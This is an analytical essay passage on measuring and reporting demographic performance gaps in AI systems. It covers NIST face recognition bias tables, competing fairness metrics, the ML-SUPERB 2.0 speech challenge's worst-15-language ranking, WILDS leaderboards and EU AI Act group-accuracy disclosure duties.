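Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, quotes NIST's objection that people had used the gender studies "to indict" the accuracy of face recognition. But NIST (2019) found large gaps in recognition too when it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

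NIST now publishes two tables of group results, which it last updated in March 2025. The first covers false matches. NIST compares portraits of people of the same sex, age band and region of birth, which is a demanding test because such people look more alike. Two sexes, five age bands and five regions make 50 groups. For each algorithm, the main columns give:

- the best rate, which is the lowest false match rate in any of the 50 groups;
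- the worst rate, which is the highest in any of them;
- the ratio of the worst rate to the best.

Other columns compare particular groups, such as women with men, people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35, and East Africans with Eastern Europeans.

The second table covers missed matches, in which an algorithm fails to recognize that two photographs show the same person. It compares only regions of birth and uses photographs taken at airport immigration desks. The results depend heavily on how the photographs are taken. Poor lighting can underexpose a dark-skinned face, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height will photograph very tall and very short people at an angle. A high rate of missed matches in one group can therefore result more from the photography than from the algorithm. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and NIST says that too few training images from a group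 can cause them.

Which table matters more depends on the use. A false match could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead the police to the wrong person, while a missed match could hold up a traveler at a border. NIST also lists each algorithm's overall rate of missed matches so readers can start with the more accurate algorithms.

### Why there are so many summary measures

Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, explain that two research groups proposed competing measures in 2021. The Swiss institute Idiap added the largest difference in false match rates between demographic groups to the largest difference in missed match rates. Its measure lies between 0 and 1, but the two kinds of error have very different scales. Suppose that two groups have false match rates of 0.001% and 0.1%, and missed match rates of 1% and 2%. The false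 match rates differ by a factor of 100 and the missed match rates by only a factor of 2. But the differences are about 0.1 and 1 percentage points, so with equal weights the difference in missed matches counts about ten times as much.

NIST proposed ratios, which solve that problem but have no upper limit and are undefined when a group has zero errors. Vemury and Howard preferred the Gini coefficient, which avoids both faults. They also warned that an algorithm that declares every pair of faces a match would count as perfectly fair.

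NIST compared several measures of bias in 2022 and found none fully suitable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' error rates. For missed matches, almost every algorithm scored between 1 and 2, so the worst-served region's error rate was at most twice the typical rate. For false matches, scores ran from just over 6 to over 300. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single measure reliable enough to assess bias.

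### Whether the gaps have narrowed

The 2022 article in Biometric Update reported that bias had decreased as developers worked on it, but that the size of the decrease was hard to measure. In August, Singal (2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*) found that the leading algorithms were now nearly equal on the older accuracy tests and that developers were competing more on other things, including results by group. But a month later, Singal (2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*) reported that the gaps between groups remained.

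Recent tests outside NIST have also found gaps between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one recognition system had 8.7 times as many false matches for Indian faces, its worst-served ethnic group, as for white faces, its best-served. For seven systems with openly available models, the ratio was between 2.8 and 3.6 on ordinary photographs.

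These lower ratios don't prove that algorithms have improved since 2019, when the ratios were 10 to 100, because the two tests used different photographs, groups and algorithms. The ratios also depend on details of the method. For example, a different cutoff for detecting duplicates raised one ratio from 8.7 to 15.7. Measuring a trend would require running old and new algorithms on the same photographs at the same overall false match rate.

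A separate NIST test, in which software estimates a person's age, shows clearer progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes lower errors and smaller gaps between groups in newly submitted algorithms. NIST colors a group's result yellow when the average error reaches 3.5 years. A new version from the company Innovatrics fell below that threshold for East African men and women. Marking results this way may encourage companies to improve them for specific groups, although nobody has tested whether it did so here.

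### Results as advertising

Companies care enough about these tables to advertise with them. In 2022 the face recognition company Corsight claimed to lead in reducing bias and announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for Black and white people of each sex. By NIST's summary measure, the algorithm's worst false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean over all groups. Both claims can be true because the test also includes other groups, and one of those may have the worst rate.

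IDEMIA Public Security (2026) likewise used top results in a NIST benchmark to promote its "leadership in trusted biometrics". Such marketing is good evidence that a high rank in a NIST test has commercial value, which developers need before they will compete for it. Because the company chooses which of many columns to quote, its announcements are poor evidence of how well a product serves any group.

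### A speech challenge that ranked by the worst 15 languages

The closest thing to a trial of the 2020 proposal was a speech recognition contest, described in *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025). Dan Jurafsky, who wrote the proposal with Ethayarajh, also coauthored this paper. Entrants had to build a system that transcribes speech and identifies the language, which the organizers tested on 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects. Entrants uploaded their models to a server and saw only the final scores, which made it hard to train on the test items.

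The organizers ranked each system on six measures and then averaged the six ranks:

1. how often it identified the language correctly;
2. its average character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters per 100 characters of the correct text;
3. the average character error rate in the 15 languages where it did worst;
4. how much its error rate varied between languages;
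5. how often it identified the language correctly from accented or dialectal speech;
6. its character error rate on that speech.

Three teams submitted five entries to the challenge, and all five ranked above the baselines the organizers built from existing models. The strongest baseline was a model called XEUS.

| Character error rate | XEUS | Best entry on that measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
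| Average over all languages | 40.2% | 20.9% | 19.3 points |
| Worst 15 languages | 82.5% | 78.4% | 4.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives 18% for the first reduction, but its results section gives 19.3 points. Either way, the best entries cut the average error rate by about half and the worst-15 error rate by only a twentieth. Most of the improvement was in the other 134 languages, whose average error rate was about 35.5% for XEUS and at most 14.5% for the entry with the best overall average. A transcript with a 78% character error rate is close to useless, so speakers of the worst 15 languages gained very little.

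This result is disappointing for the prediction that reporting the worst-off group's score would lead developers to raise it. But there are several other possible explanations:

- The worst 15 languages determined only one of the six ranks. With so few entries, a team could gain only a few places on that measure, and it could gain as many on any of the others.
- Ten of the test languages were missing from the training data that the organizers supplied. Entrants could use other data, but there may have been little to find. Whisper, an existing model from OpenAI, had an error rate of 40.7% in languages it had seen in training and 76.2% in the rest.
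- The 15 languages can differ from one system to another. If a team greatly improves one of its worst languages, another language takes its place in the average. The 4.1 points may therefore understate the gain for the languages where XEUS did worst.
- Some of the errors may come from the test. Chen and colleagues found Serbian transcripts in the Latin alphabet in one source and in Cyrillic in another, and a system that writes the right words in the other alphabet gets nearly every character wrong. They corrected the problems they found, but others may remain.
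- Each language had only ten minutes of test speech, so the scores are imprecise.

There was also no comparable challenge without the worst-15 measure, so nobody knows how the same teams would have done if ranked by the average alone. They might have improved the worst languages even less. The results from three teams show that adding such a measure doesn't guarantee much progress for the worst-off, but they can't show that the measure had no effect.

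The gains on accents and dialects also need a caveat. The best entry's character error rate was 38.5%, which was 30.2 points lower than that of XEUS, but XEUS was a weak baseline for this kind of speech. Whisper, the strongest existing model, had an error rate of 44.3%, only 5.8 points higher than the best entry's.

### WILDS and the language-model leaderboards

WILDS ranks models by their worst group on CivilComments, by their worst region on one satellite-image task, and by the worse of urban and rural areas on another, which involves estimating wealth. On a set of Amazon reviews, it uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which comes closer to measuring how badly individuals are served. On the other six datasets, the official score is a measure of overall performance.

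Researchers have raised the official scores on both CivilComments and the satellite images. Minimax training hadn't helped on the satellite images, where the strongest entries were fine-tuned versions of large pretrained image models such as CLIP. This agrees with broader evidence that better pretraining can help the worst group more than a special training objective.

Most entrants to the WILDS leaderboard are researchers who already wanted to solve this kind of problem, and they gain a publication rather than customers. WILDS shows that a worst-group leaderboard is workable and that people can make progress on it, but it gives little evidence of how a company would respond if the ranking affected its sales.

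The best-known leaderboards for language models haven't adopted worst-group scoring. Chatbot Arena has separate rankings for several languages, but its main ranking pools the votes, so languages with many voters count for more. HELM's main rankings combine results across tests and don't single out the lowest. Readers can sometimes work out a model's weakest language from such sites, but the main rankings aren't based on it. Developers' own reports are inconsistent, as the changes between Anthropic's system cards show. Six years after Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposal, worst-group scores are still mainly reported among researchers.

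### Disclosure required by law

A law can require developers to report group results that they would rather not publish. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including software for hiring, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces at a distance. The developer's technical documentation must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. The instructions for the organization using the system must also describe its performance for those groups "when appropriate".

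The act does not require a worst-group score or a minimum level for any group. The developer has considerable freedom to decide which groups are relevant, so that choice can hide a problem, as it can on a benchmark. The technical documentation goes to regulators, not the public. The instructions will go into a public EU database for most of the listed uses, but not for policing, migration or border control, where a mistake can be especially harmful.

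The act does help with missing group labels. It lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if other data isn't enough and they meet strict safeguards.

The original text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under this proposal, developers would not have to supply group results for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

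Even then, the duties won't cover many of the products in this section. The high-risk list excludes software that only confirms people are who they claim to be, the use that NIST's tables measure most directly. Providers of general-purpose language models have had separate documentation duties since August 2025, but these don't require them to document accuracy by group or language.
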